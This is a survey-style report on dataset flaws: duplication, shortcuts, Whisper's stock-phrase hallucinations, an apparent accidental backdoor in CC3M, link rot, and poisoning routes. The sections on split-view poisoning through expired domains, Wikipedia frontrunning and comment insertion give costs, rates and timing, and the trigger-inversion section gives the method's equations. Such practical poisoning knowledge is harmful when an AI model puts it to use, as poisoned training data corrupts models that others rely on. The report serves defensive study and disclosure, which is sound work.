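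Near-copies of training images in a test set can raise accuracy substantially where copies are common. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) examines image classifiers trained to recognise malicious program files that have been converted into pictures. On three published datasets, accuracy was 15.8, 22.0 and 1.8 points higher for test images with a near-copy in the training set than for the others. Each comparison uses a single trained model, so the size of the training set cannot explain the gap, although the copied images may also have been easier to classify. Scores also fell when near-copies were removed from the whole dataset, but the smaller training set could have caused that drop. A further experiment therefore kept the test set free of copies and varied only the training set. Adding duplicates of training images did not restore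 the high scores, which suggests that the copies in the test set had caused them.

Training and test sets can share labels as well as images. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026) examined collections of human caption ratings, which researchers use to train automatic graders. The training set of one collection, Spica, contains 68.4% of the test samples of another, Polaris, and nearly all the shared image-caption pairs have the same average human rating in both. The overlap is only 32% when each image-caption pair is counted once rather than once per rating, so a contamination figure means little without the unit of counting.

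*Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026), an audit of public brain scans, recommends scoring a model again without the copied images to see whether its score falls. It warns that an unchanged score does not prove skill, because the model may do well for other reasons, such as a close resemblance between the remaining images and the training scans. The audit therefore also tests models on images from a separate source.

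Duplicates are hard to identify because similar images are not always copies. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) found that its automatic detector flagged scans of different patients taken from the same angle as readily as true copies, so the flagged pairs had to be checked by eye. *FineVision* (2025), a large open collection for training models on images and text, compared its images with the test images of 66 public benchmarks and studied the effect of removing the matches. The published dataset still contains the matches because a high similarity score does not prove that a test image has leaked. Anyone who wants a clean test has to remove them first.

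## Accidental patterns that models learn from a platform

Labelling mistakes that share a visible pattern don't cancel out the way random mistakes mostly do, because a model that learns the pattern predicts its training labels better.

Suppose someone trains a yes-or-no carton detector on 100,000 photos, of which 1,000 show cartons. A wholesaler's website supplied 400 of the photos, all with its watermark, and 300 of those show cartons. A model that uses only the overall frequency of cartons gives every photo a 1% chance of showing one. Its loss is 4.61 on each watermarked carton photo and 0.01 on each of the other 100 watermarked photos. A model that has learned to detect the watermark can give all 400 a 75% chance instead, for a loss of 0.29 on each carton photo and 1.39 on each of the others. This cuts the total loss on the 400 photos from about 1,380 to about 225. Ten times as many photos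 from the same websites would make both totals ten times larger, so the watermark would be just as useful to the model.

The watermark here is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with what the label means. Shortcuts often come from sampling bias, the difference between what people upload and what exists in the world. Sampling bias can do harm even when every label is correct. An accidental backdoor is an unplanned association so strong that adding one pattern to almost any image makes the model give the same answer.

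### What people choose to upload

Some countries supply far more photos than others. In *No Classification without Representation* (2017), Shankar, Halpern and colleagues traced the origins of ImageNet's photos as far as they could and found that about 45% came from the United States, 2.1% from India and 1% from China. A classifier trained on Open Images, another large photo collection, recognised bridegrooms from Ethiopia and Pakistan less consistently than those from the United States and Australia. Adding more photos of American weddings would not have helped much. These measurements are from 2017 and don't show how large the gap is in current models.

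People also photograph objects in predictable positions, such as chairs standing upright on floors and hammers lying flat or hanging on a wall. For *ObjectNet* (2019), Barbu, Mayo and colleagues paid people to photograph household objects at home in assigned rooms, rotations and viewpoints, so a chair might lie on its back in a bathroom. The 50,000 images cover 313 kinds of object, 113 of which also appear in ImageNet. On these shared categories, leading recognisers were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate than on ImageNet.

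More varied training data closed much of this gap. Radford and colleagues compared CLIP with an older network, ResNet-101, that had the same 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet. On ObjectNet, CLIP scored 72.3% and ResNet-101 scored 32.6%. Web captions cover many more kinds of picture than ImageNet's search queries did, so sampling bias depends partly on how widely the collectors searched.

### Watermarks and printed words

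The carton example has a real counterpart in ImageNet, where researchers already knew that Chinese watermarks affect how networks recognise the "carton" class. *Mark My Words* (2023) identified many other classes with the same problem, and all the networks in the study were sensitive to the watermarks. Developers often retrain an ImageNet network for another task, which can carry the sensitivity into the new model. Leaving out the network's most watermark-sensitive internal features before retraining suppressed the effect with no significant loss of accuracy.

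Models can also learn to rely on a photographer's credit. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues examined a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC, an older set of Flickr photos. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the set carried the same source tag, and the classifier used the tag to identify horses. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier labeled the picture "horse".

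Words printed in images are a more widespread shortcut, because web captions often repeat them. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) includes a graphic about healthy habits for "swim parents" whose caption uses the same words as the graphic. CLIP's training rewards any way of matching an image to its caption, so the model can match this pair by reading a few printed words, without learning what a swimmer looks like.

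CLIP learns to read text in images, at least roughly. *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (2022) tested the image network without the caption network. Given a picture of the written word "playground", the image network had to find a photo of a playground. It was less accurate than CLIP is at matching ordinary captions to photos, but far better than chance. The best-known demonstration of the harm is in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), by Goh, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, which developed CLIP. They stuck a handwritten note reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod with 99.7% confidence.

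*Parrot Captions* traces CLIP's bias toward printed text to the training data. About half of the images in LAION's English-language collection contain printed text. The researchers selected training subsets based on whether the images contained text, how much of the caption also appeared in the image, and how far CLIP's match score fell when they removed the printed words. Models trained on captions that repeat printed text readily learned to spot text but learned less about what the images show.

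This finding also reveals a weakness in LAION's main filter, which kept the pairs that CLIP scored as good matches. CLIP gives high scores to images that contain their own captions, so the filter favors pairs that teach the shortcut. A filter built from a trained model tends to share that model's weaknesses, which can skew the dataset even without an attacker.

### Backgrounds in action videos

The Kinetics workers confirmed that each clip showed the action in its label, but a correctly labeled clip of skiing still nearly always contains snow. *Removing the Background by Adding the Background* (2020) reports that a model trained on only three frames per video could reach 85% accuracy on UCF-101, an older action dataset. Three frames show little movement, so much of that score must come from objects, poses and places.

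In *Seeing Beyond the Scene*, Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky (2025) tested what newer models rely on, using videos in which a person performs one action in front of the background of another, such as someone eating ice cream on a basketball court. CLIP, which saw only the middle frame of each video and chose among 400 actions, named the person's action 4.3% of the time and the action that belonged to the background 15.1% of the time.

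A second test gave the models five choices: both of these actions and three random ones. The models in this test included SigLIP2, a newer relative of CLIP, and InternVL3, a 2025 model that takes several frames and answers questions about them.

| Model | Input | Chose the person's action | Chose the background's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-Only, a video classifier | Several frames | 35.8% | 55.4% |
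| CLIP | One frame | 29.3% | 53.7% |
| SigLIP2 | One frame | 25.5% | 58.9% |
| InternVL3, 8 billion parameters | Several frames | 40.3% | 48.8% |
| InternVL3, 78 billion parameters | Several frames | 45.7% | 48.4% |

The effect was still present in 2025, though weaker in models that combine video with language. A nearly tenfold increase in size made InternVL3 better at recognising the person's action but hardly reduced how often it chose the action suggested by the background. Giving it more frames improved both. Distinctive backgrounds were the most misleading. When someone doing something else stood in front of a weather map, CLIP predicted "presenting weather forecast" 89% of the time. It never made the corresponding mistake with backgrounds from "playing clarinet" videos, probably because people play the clarinet in many places.

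Removing the background is a poor remedy. Zhou and colleagues trained the Slow-Only classifier on cut-out people and reduced its background errors from 23.4% to 2.1%, but its accuracy on ordinary Kinetics clips fell from 49.9% to 23.5%, because the background can be real evidence of the action, as snow is of skiing. Giving the classifier both the original and the cut-out version worked better, raising ordinary accuracy by about two points and lowering background errors by three to four. Changing the prompt also helped a little. The best automatically written prompt cut the background errors of GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, by 9.85 points.

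### "Thanks for watching"

OpenAI trained its speech recogniser, Whisper, on web recordings and their existing transcripts. Subtitles on web videos include closing phrases and subtitler credits, some of which appear when nobody is speaking. A model trained on enough of these subtitles can learn to output such phrases when the audio contains no speech.

Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 files of noises, natural sounds and silence. They had removed recordings tagged as music or human voices, so the correct transcript was always empty. Whisper produced text for 40.3% of the files. "Thank you" made up 24.8% of these outputs and "thanks for watching" 10.3%. Rarer outputs included "hello everyone welcome to my channel" and "subtitles by the amara org community", a credit to a group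 of volunteer subtitlers. Barański and colleagues think training on video transcripts is a strong factor. They did not search the training data, which OpenAI has not released, but the subtitling credit probably came from such transcripts.

The particular sound mattered less than one might expect, since the same files produced different phrases when the researchers cut them to different lengths. The share of clips with invented words was 52% at one second, 12% at ten seconds and 62% at thirty seconds. Whisper apparently defaults to a few familiar sentences when the audio contains little usable information, so its inventions are systematic, as *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) also concludes from earlier work.

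*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) still found the problem in September 2026, when it tested the same model, Whisper large-v3, without fixing the language in advance. The model wrote words for 26 of 42 clips of room tone, 97.0% of 600 music clips and 89.9% of 1,168 clips of other sounds. It is an older model, but people still download it about 4.6 million times a month. Whisper also wrote words for 99.9% of 4,421 real recordings without speech, but that figure is much less informative, since most of those recordings entered the test set because Whisper had failed on them. The content of those outputs is more informative, as 53.6% exactly matched an entry in a list of known stock phrases, compared with roughly 20% on clips that did contain speech.

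Cleaning the training data may not remove this pattern. Developers often train smaller recognisers on Whisper's transcripts after filtering out the invented ones. Zolkepli argues that this leaves no silent recordings with empty transcripts in the training data, so the smaller model has no examples of when to write nothing. Adding silence and noise to the training data reduces invented text, but it can also make the model miss real speech. A Malaysian version of Whisper trained this way produced words for only 9.3% of the non-speech sounds, but it transcribed only 41.1% of the stock phrases when they were actually spoken, compared with 69.8% for large-v3.

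Zolkepli therefore trained Whisper on both recordings without speech and 22,845 synthetic clips in which a voice says the phrases. Across 33 pairs of training runs that differed only in whether they included these synthetic clips, including them reduced invented words on real recordings in 31 pairs and improved recovery of the phrases in 32. The best model produced words for 2.4% of silent clips and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases. Deleting "thanks for watching" from the training set could not have achieved this, because people do say it and the model lacked evidence of when the phrase belongs in a transcript.

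### The birthday cakes in CC3M

CC3M is a Google dataset of about 3.3 million web images with cleaned-up alt text. Researchers often use it to train small versions of CLIP and to study backdoors that they plant in it themselves. While testing a detector for unusual training examples, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, 2025) found what looked like a backdoor that nobody had planted. The dataset contained 798 nearly identical pictures of a birthday cake, all captioned "the birthday cake with candles in the form of a number icon". These pictures made up about 0.03% of the data, three times the share that Huang and colleagues say is enough for an almost perfect planted backdoor.

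The problem with these cake pictures is how many there are, which a filter that checks one image-caption pair at a time cannot detect. *Conceptual 12M* (Changpinyo, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) describes the automatic checks Google used to build CC3M. They covered the image's size and format, the wording of the text, and whether objects detected in the image also appeared in the caption. Each cake picture passes these checks because it shows a cake and has a caption about a cake.

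Google's cleaning may partly explain why so many captions are identical. It replaced names with general terms such as "actor", and digits with a placeholder. If a stock-image site had captioned its cakes "number 1", "number 2" and so on, replacing the digits could have made hundreds of different captions identical. Nobody has confirmed that this happened.

To test whether the cakes had created a backdoor, Huang and colleagues tried to recover its trigger from a trained model. The method, which *BEAGLE* (2023) calls trigger inversion, starts with a model, a few ordinary images and a suspected answer. A computer then searches for a single pattern that makes the model give that answer on all of the images. In a common version, $\delta$ is the pattern and $m$ is a mask that sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces, from 0 for none to 1 for all. The altered image is

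$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\delta,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The search adjusts $m$ and $\delta$ to minimise

$$\sum_{x} \ell\big(f(x'), y\big) + \lambda \lVert m\rVert_1 .$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss of the model $f$ with the suspected answer $y$ as the target, and the second term penalises large patterns. Unlike ordinary training, the procedure keeps the model fixed and changes the image.

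Huang and colleagues then added the recovered pattern to ImageNet's test images. According to their project page, *Detect CLIP Backdoor Samples*, they had the model choose among ImageNet's 1,000 categories plus the cake caption. With a trigger recovered from their own CC3M model, 92.38% of the images were classified as the cake. They repeated the procedure with a public model from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP. That model was trained on CC12M, a larger Google dataset, and the trigger recovered from it worked on 98.8% of the images.

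### How much a recovered trigger proves

These success rates show that the models had a weakness, but not that the 798 cakes caused it, because a search of this kind can succeed even on models with no suspicious training images. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) found 315 such weaknesses in 56 ordinary models from the internet, with at least one in every model. One pattern covered only 0.9% of the picture and made the model put 93.82% of ImageNet's test images in the chosen class, slightly higher than the success rate for the cake trigger on the CC3M model. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) found single patterns that steer many different CLIP models towards a chosen answer, again without tampering with their training data.

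As a control, Huang and colleagues searched for a trigger that would make the models answer with a shark. The trigger they found reached only 45.37% and 13.09%. This is not good evidence that the cake is special, because the search for the cake trigger began with a picture of a cake, whereas the search for the shark trigger began with random values. A picture of a cake already matches a caption about a cake, and any competent model should detect one pasted onto a photo of a dog. Starting the shark search from a picture of a shark would have made the comparison fairer.

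The result for the public model is even harder to attribute to the cakes. The 798 pictures were in CC3M, but this model was trained on CC12M. Google meant the two datasets to be separate, and Google Research's download page, *Conceptual 12M* (2021), lists an overlap of about 63,000 addresses. If those were a random sample of CC3M, they would include only about 15 of the cakes. CC12M could contain the same pictures under other addresses, but its captions kept their digits, so hundreds of numbered cakes would probably not share one caption there. Yet the trigger worked better on this model than on the one trained with all the cakes.

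Training a second CC3M model without the 798 pictures would largely settle whether the cakes caused the trigger. If the same search, from the same starting picture, then produced a much weaker trigger, the cakes would be the likely cause. Huang and colleagues did not report such a test. Pasting one of the original cakes onto other photos would also help, because the training data included those cakes but not the optimised pattern.

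The cake images may well have had the effect that Huang and colleagues suspect, since hundreds of near-copies with one caption are exactly what an attacker would plant. But the published evidence that the images were repeated is much stronger than the evidence that they had this effect.

### Noise, bias or a security flaw

If the cakes did create the backdoor, sampling bias best describes the cause, since one kind of image appears hundreds of times because of how some website published its icons and how Google collected them. The cakes are not label noise, because their captions are accurate, if clumsy. They are not a shortcut either, because a birthday cake is closely related to the phrase "birthday cake". It was not data poisoning, because nobody did it on purpose.

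The resulting rule would still be a backdoor, because the definition concerns what the model does when it sees a pattern, regardless of who put the pattern there. Tao and colleagues take this view and call such weaknesses vulnerabilities whether or not anyone planted them. They compare these vulnerabilities to ordinary software bugs, which attackers exploit without having written them. They also require that a person looking at the altered image still see its original content. A small cake in the corner of a dog photo would meet this condition, but a cake that covers the dog would not, and the model's answer would then be correct.

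Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that without assumptions about what normal images look like, no method can tell a planted trigger from a feature that was already in the data. They pasted hats onto some of ImageNet's cat photos, leaving the labels unchanged, and the trained model became more likely to answer "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. They also found that adding a tennis ball to a photo could make a model trained on unaltered ImageNet data answer "tennis ball". A defence that removes every strong association would therefore remove some useful ones, as happened when Zhou and colleagues took away the backgrounds.

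Accidents still differ from attacks in practice, because attackers choose an answer that serves them. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) shows that everyday objects in public photo collections can serve as triggers, but only after someone relabels the images that contain them. Nobody relabelled the cakes, and the answer they lead to is of little use to anyone. The model could choose the cake caption only after it was added to ImageNet's categories for the test. A company that sorts photos into its own categories would probably never include that caption.

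## Datasets made of links, and content that changes after collection

The birthday cake pictures were already in CC3M when Google compiled it. But CC3M is a dataset of links, like LAION-5B and Kinetics, so anyone who trains on it today downloads the pictures from the original websites, years after Google's program processed them.

Suppose a compiler's program found the woman's photo of her dog in 2021, and a company downloads the list in 2026. By then, she may have deleted the photo, replaced it with a sharper copy or stopped paying for her domain name, the part of the address that she rents. If $x(t)$ is the file that the address returns at time $t$ and $c$ is the caption in the list, the compiler collected the pair $(x(2021), c)$, but the company trains on $(x(2026), c)$.

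### Deleted videos and dead links

Most of the change is loss, as users delete videos or make them private and YouTube removes others for breaking its rules. *A Short Note on the Kinetics-700-2020 Human Action Dataset* (Smaira, Carreira and colleagues, 2020) reports that 273,492 of the original 306,245 Kinetics clips from 2017 were still online in October 2020. The loss was 10.7% in about three and a half years, or a little over 3% a year.

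Other estimates are close but don't agree exactly. *MoViNets* (2021) gives a loss of about 4% a year. Its count was made three weeks earlier but found about 4,600 fewer training clips. Deleted videos don't come back, so part of any such figure must depend on how and from where someone tries to download the videos. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Video Action Recognition* (2020) puts the loss at 5% a year, although it counts about 280,000 clips left out of just over 300,000, which implies less than 3% a year.

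AudioSet is a 2017 Google collection of about two million ten-second YouTube clips labelled by sound. About 18% of the clips were gone by March 2024, according to *Audio-Language Datasets of Scenes and Events* (2024). A team that trained on AudioSet more recently could not obtain about 350,000 clips (roughly 17%) and discarded about 50,000 more with missing sound or damaged frames, according to *Semantic Noise Reduction via Teacher-Guided Dual-Path Audio-Visual Representation Learning* (2026).

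Some kinds of video disappear faster than others. *A First Look at Scams on YouTube* (2021) rechecked its videos after five months and found that 30% of the scam videos were gone, compared with 11% of the rest. The Movieclips channel, which posts film scenes, lost only 0.3% of its videos in eight months of 2020, according to a count quoted in *HAPACT* (2026). The videos still available from an old YouTube dataset therefore probably include a larger share from professional channels, and a smaller share that broke the rules, than the original dataset did.

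| Videos | Time since release or first collection | Share gone |
|---|---|---|
| Kinetics-400 | 3 years 5 months | 10.7% |
| Kinetics-600 | 2 years 2 months | 5.3% |
| Kinetics-700 | 1 year 3 months | 2.6% |
| AudioSet | About 7 years | About 18% |
| Ordinary videos in the scam study | 5 months | 10.6% |
| Scam videos in the same study | 5 months | 30.1% |
| Movieclips channel | 8 months | 0.3% |

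Losing clips makes a model somewhat worse. Smaira and colleagues trained one small network on different numbers of clips per action. With 600 it named the right action for 58.1% of the validation clips, and with 500 for 55.7%. Losing a sixth of the examples, about the share AudioSet has lost, therefore lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points. In response, the DeepMind team made a new edition, collecting new clips for the 123 rarest actions until each had at least 700.

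The larger problem for researchers is that two groups who download the same list a year apart get different data. *Computer Audition* (2024) makes this point about AudioSet. A small difference between two published scores may therefore come from the downloads. Many researchers now avoid the live links. *Human Activity Recognition in an Open World* (2022) used the CVDF foundation's stored copy of Kinetics, which was much more complete than what YouTube still served, and *MVEB* (2026), a large video benchmark, did the same. New link datasets still appear, however. The HAPACT team released its dataset in October 2026 as video identifiers with timestamps because the film studios own the footage.

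Lists of images also decay. *DataComp* (2023) reports that only about 16.8 billion of about 40 billion attempted image downloads succeeded, because links were dead or servers limited download speed. The resulting dataset, CommonPool, was published as a table of 12.8 billion image addresses, so every later user has to scrape the web again (*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, 2025). *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) found that about 10% of LAION-5B's links were dead.

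In the most recent count, Oh, Park and colleagues had tried 371.8 million DataComp addresses by early April 2026, and 76.1% had delivered a file (*A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions*, 2026). Servers refused access for 6.5% and returned a "not found" error for 6.4%. For another 2.9% (10.9 million), the domain name no longer resolved to a server.

### New pictures under old captions

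A dead link only removes an example, but a link that still returns a file can do more damage, because the file may have nothing to do with the caption. Many image hosts return a picture of a notice when a photo has been deleted. While looking for unusual examples in CC3M, Huang and colleagues found pictures with the words "this image is no longer available" that the downloader had recorded as successful downloads, each still paired with the caption of the photo it had replaced.

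Error pages can also arrive under an image's file name. *Theia* (2026), which needed 100,000 photos from a list of disaster pictures called Incidents1M, used a custom downloader that kept a file only after it had arrived complete and tried another address when one failed. This prevents broken files but would not catch an error notice that arrives as a valid image.

A placeholder is fairly harmless label noise. The same notice appears with thousands of unrelated captions, so the model has no single wrong answer to learn. Huang and colleagues think such junk helps explain why they could delete the most unusual tenth of their CC3M pairs without a significant loss of accuracy. The harm would be greater if whoever controls the address deliberately chose a new picture to pair with the old caption.

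### Expired domain names

Carlini and colleagues examined whether a stranger could deliberately change the content behind a dataset's links, in work first released in 2023 and published in final form in 2024. Users of a link dataset trust that each address still returns what the compiler saw there, and almost none check. Carlini and colleagues call exploiting this trust split-view poisoning, because the compiler and the later downloader see different content at the same address.

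Datasets made of links are vulnerable because domain registrations expire. If the holder of a domain does not renew it, anyone can register the name and control what every old address under it returns. An attacker who bought a lapsed domain would not have to break into anything or guess when the next download will happen, because every download after the purchase would get the new content. The attacker could not change the captions or the list of links, however, and so could only use pictures that already have suitable captions and whose domains have lapsed.

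Carlini and colleagues used two data centres to look up every domain name in ten datasets, in May and again in August 2022. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups found nothing. They then calculated what share of each dataset's images someone could control by spending up to $1,000 on expired domains that were for sale. Their table also includes three datasets released after the first version of the paper.

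| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Controllable for $1,000 | Full downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMC4-FF | 2023 | 375 | 0.14% | At least 0.01% | – |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 276 | 0.24% | At least 0.02% | – |
| OBELISC | 2023 | 353 | 0.09% | At least 0.01% | – |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | At least 0.01% | At least 7 |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | At least 0.02% | At least 4 |
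| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | At least 0.02% | At least 2 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | At least 0.10% | At least 5 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | At least 0.05% | At least 10 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | At least 0.12% | – |
| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | At least 0.08% | At least 29 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | At least 0.17% | At least 3 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | At least 0.61% | At least 7 |
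| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | At least 0.32% | At least 15 |

At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have been enough to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 pictures. Carlini and colleagues use 0.01% as their reference point because researchers had earlier planted backdoors in CLIP models by poisoning about that share of the training pairs. The shares in the table are small, but all are at least 0.01%.

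Older datasets are generally more exposed because more of their domains have had time to lapse, but new ones are vulnerable too. COYO-700M, a set of image-text pairs, was released while Carlini and colleagues were doing their research, and they tested it that day. Already, 0.1% of its image links pointed to expired domains that could be bought for less than $1,000 in total. Collecting the data had taken nearly a year, and some of the websites collected first had disappeared before collection ended.

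Oh and colleagues report a figure of 2.9% for DataComp in 2026, about five times the highest share for any part of LAION-5B in the table. This suggests that exposure keeps growing after release. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since a domain name can fail a lookup temporarily without having expired, and many expired names are not for sale. Still, a list from 2023 now contains millions of addresses that may no longer be under anyone's control.

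### Who was still downloading

Control of an old address matters only if someone still visits it, and most people who work with these datasets might have downloaded them long ago or copied them from a colleague. To check whether people still requested images from such addresses, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each dataset and recorded the requests for twelve months from August 2022. According to the abstract of Carlini's talk *Practical poisoning of machine learning models*, these purchases gave the team control over 0.01% of each dataset, so they actually carried out the attack's first step. They changed no training data, because their server answered every image request with "not found".

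About 15 million requests arrived each month, including some from web crawlers and other visitors with no interest in the datasets. To identify real downloads, Carlini and colleagues counted a visitor only if it requested at least 90% of the images they controlled in one dataset, sent requests to all six domains, and sent at least half of its requests to that dataset's addresses. Many visitors also requested the images in the same order as the published list. That order is random, so these visitors were almost certainly working through the list.

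They counted more than 800 such downloads in six months. The true number is probably higher, because the method misses anyone who splits a download between several machines or fetches only part of a dataset, as most users do with collections of billions of images. The count doesn't show who the downloaders were or whether they trained a model.

### The search for past attacks

The weakness had existed for years and was cheap to exploit, so Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already exploited it. They searched for domains that had changed owners since the dataset's release and now returned different images.

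For CC3M, they had the original images from 2018 to compare with. Among domains with more than ten images, one had changed owners and no longer served the original images. A domain squatter, someone who buys lapsed names to resell them or earn money from stray visitors, had bought it and returned an advertisement for every image request. A stricter comparison that detected any change to a file found two more domains, but both still belonged to their original owners, who had let the registration lapse temporarily and re-encoded their images.

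Nobody had kept the original files for LAION-400M, so Carlini and colleagues checked the current images against numerical summaries that CLIP had produced when LAION built the dataset. By August 2022, nine months after release, 183 million of the 408 million images no longer matched closely. Even a harmless change could fail this test, and there were far too many cases to inspect, so they sampled a few thousand of the 4.2 million affected domains, including the 700 with the most changed images. Some were for sale, some had removed their content, and many still belonged to the same people, but none looked malicious.

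This is good evidence that neither dataset had suffered a large attack by that time. It is weaker evidence against a small attack, since the search skipped domains with ten or fewer images in CC3M and checked only about one in a thousand affected domains in LAION-400M. The search also could not detect an owner who kept a domain and maliciously changed the images on it. The advertisement does show that a stranger had taken over an address in a well-known training set and was serving different content there, though it did no particular harm because he was after clicks.

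### Other ways in: Wikipedia edits and comments

Buying a domain gives an attacker lasting control over it, but Carlini and colleagues also studied attackers who control a page for only a few minutes, with Wikipedia's text as their example. Wikipedia asks people not to crawl its live site and instead publishes complete copies, twice a month for the English edition. Volunteers revert most vandalism within minutes, but if an article is copied before the revert, the vandalised version stays in that copy permanently. Making a full copy takes nearly a day and follows a regular order, so an outsider can roughly predict when each article will be copied. Carlini and colleagues use the term "frontrunning poisoning" for a malicious edit timed to land just before then.

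They made no edits themselves and estimated the success rate from 18 months of Wikipedia's edit history. An edit fails if it comes after the copy, or if someone reverts it before the copy. For a set of articles $D$, the estimated share of edits that get through is

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i\in D} \mathbb{1}[\text{edit } i \text{ precedes the copy}]\cdot P(\text{nobody reverts edit } i \text{ before the copy}),$$

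where the first factor is 1 if the edit is in time and 0 if it isn't. With the best choice of timing, the result was 6.5%. The estimate is deliberately cautious. The exact moment of each copy is unknown, and the calculation assumes the earliest possible moment when testing whether an edit was too late and the latest possible one when testing whether a volunteer had time to revert it.

A single well-timed edit to a typical article would therefore have about a one in fifteen chance of entering the copy. Carlini and colleagues expect bans and limits on editing speed to stop an attacker long before they could corrupt 6.5% of Wikipedia at once. They found 22 of 35 other language editions easier to attack than the English one, with a median of 8.2% and a maximum of 25.3%, mainly because smaller editions take less time to copy and the timing of the copying is easier to predict.

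Wikipedia could easily reduce the risk. If it copied articles in random order over 24 hours, about 89.5% of them would be safe from a badly timed copy. It could also hold each copy for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem after Carlini and colleagues reported it to them before publishing.

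The 6.5% estimate is for text, so it applies mostly to language models. Lists of image addresses don't come from these copies, and the estimate doesn't cover how long a vandalised photo stays on Wikipedia.

In July 2026 a second study examined a way in that requires neither buying a domain nor good timing. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, asked how often a comment under somebody else's article would end up in a language model's training data. Of 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl snapshot, 3.4% had a comment section. When the researchers put their own text in place of existing comments, 71.9% of the insertions survived the step that turns a web page into plain text. Then came the filters of a modern training pipeline, which remove odd formatting, languages other than English and low-quality writing. Only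 5.5% of the remaining pages passed all of them. Multiplied together, this gives

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013,$$

or about 0.13% of crawled pages. That sounds like very little, but Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the training collection whose filters they used.

This study improves on earlier work by following the planted text through the filters instead of assuming it gets past them. The filters removed about 95% of it, mostly by rejecting the whole page. Pages with their ordinary comments survived at a similar rate, 7.2%, so the filters did not single out the planted text.

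The first number, 0.13%, is the weakest. Graf and colleagues edited stored copies of pages and, for good ethical reasons, posted nothing on the live web. They counted a page with a comment section as open to insertion, even though many sites require an account, hold comments for approval or delete spam, so the figure is better read as an upper limit than as a forecast. They also tested automated advertisements, which let outsiders put content on even more pages, but the text of the advertisements never reached the plain-text version.

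The study changes little for image datasets. A text comment normally doesn't add a photo to a page or alter the alt text of existing photos, so it would not enter a collection like LAION's. The study does show that outsiders can get material into a crawl through other people's pages, and some websites also let visitors post pictures. Nobody seems to have measured how many of those pictures reach a training set.

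### What an uploader can change on YouTube and Flickr

The domain attack does not work directly on the large platforms. YouTube's domain is not going to lapse, and a stranger can't take over a deleted video's address because every new upload gets a new one. The remaining risk is that uploaders change the content at addresses they already control, and how much they can change depends on the platform.

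According to YouTube's *Replace or delete your video*, users cannot replace a video, but they can change its title, description, category and privacy setting, or delete it permanently. According to YouTube's *Trim your videos*, they can also cut out the beginning, middle or end while keeping the video's address, views and comments. Owners outside YouTube's Partner Programme may be unable to save edits to a video with more than 100,000 views, except to blur faces. Since June 2025, owners have been unable to restore the original after saving an edit.

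Trimming a video can make its labels wrong in datasets such as Kinetics and AudioSet, which identify clips by their start and end times. If an uploader removes a 30-second greeting from the beginning of a cooking video, a clip listed as 1:00 to 1:10 now contains what used to be at 1:30 to 1:40. The clip might still be labeled "peeling potatoes" but show someone frying them. The uploader means no harm and probably doesn't know the dataset exists.

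Captions are easier to change than the video itself. Owners can edit the text, upload a new caption file or remove the captions (YouTube's *Edit or remove captions*). In LAION-5B, the caption is fixed in the list but the picture can change. When a company collects YouTube videos and their subtitles to train a speech recogniser, the recording is nearly fixed, but the subtitles that serve as its label can change until the day of the download. Few owners seem to make such changes in practice. The vast majority of the videos in the scam study still had the same metadata after five months.

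Some music videos are an exception to the rule against replacement. Vevo's *Video Replacements* describes how the company, which distributes music videos, can have YouTube swap the file behind an existing address. YouTube must approve each request. It accepts corrections such as better sound or a fixed typo but is likely to reject new scenes or changed lyrics, so the process is a poor tool for an attack. Vimeo, a smaller platform, is much more permissive and advertises the ability to swap a file while keeping its address (*Replace video files without breaking existing URLs or embeds*).

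Flickr lets users replace a photo, though not a video, and what a dataset's users then receive depends on the kind of address it lists. The blogger alexwlchan tested this in *What happens when you replace a photo on Flickr?* and found that the photo keeps its identification number but gets a new "secret", a short code that Flickr assigns to the file. The direct address of the image file contains this code, as Flickr's *Photo Image URLs* shows. A list of direct addresses therefore leads to the old file for as long as Flickr keeps it, and to nothing after that. The blogger could not establish how long Flickr keeps the old file. A program that looks up photos by number gets the new picture, and the change would be hard to detect because the posting date stays the same and the "last update" field also changes for ordinary edits.

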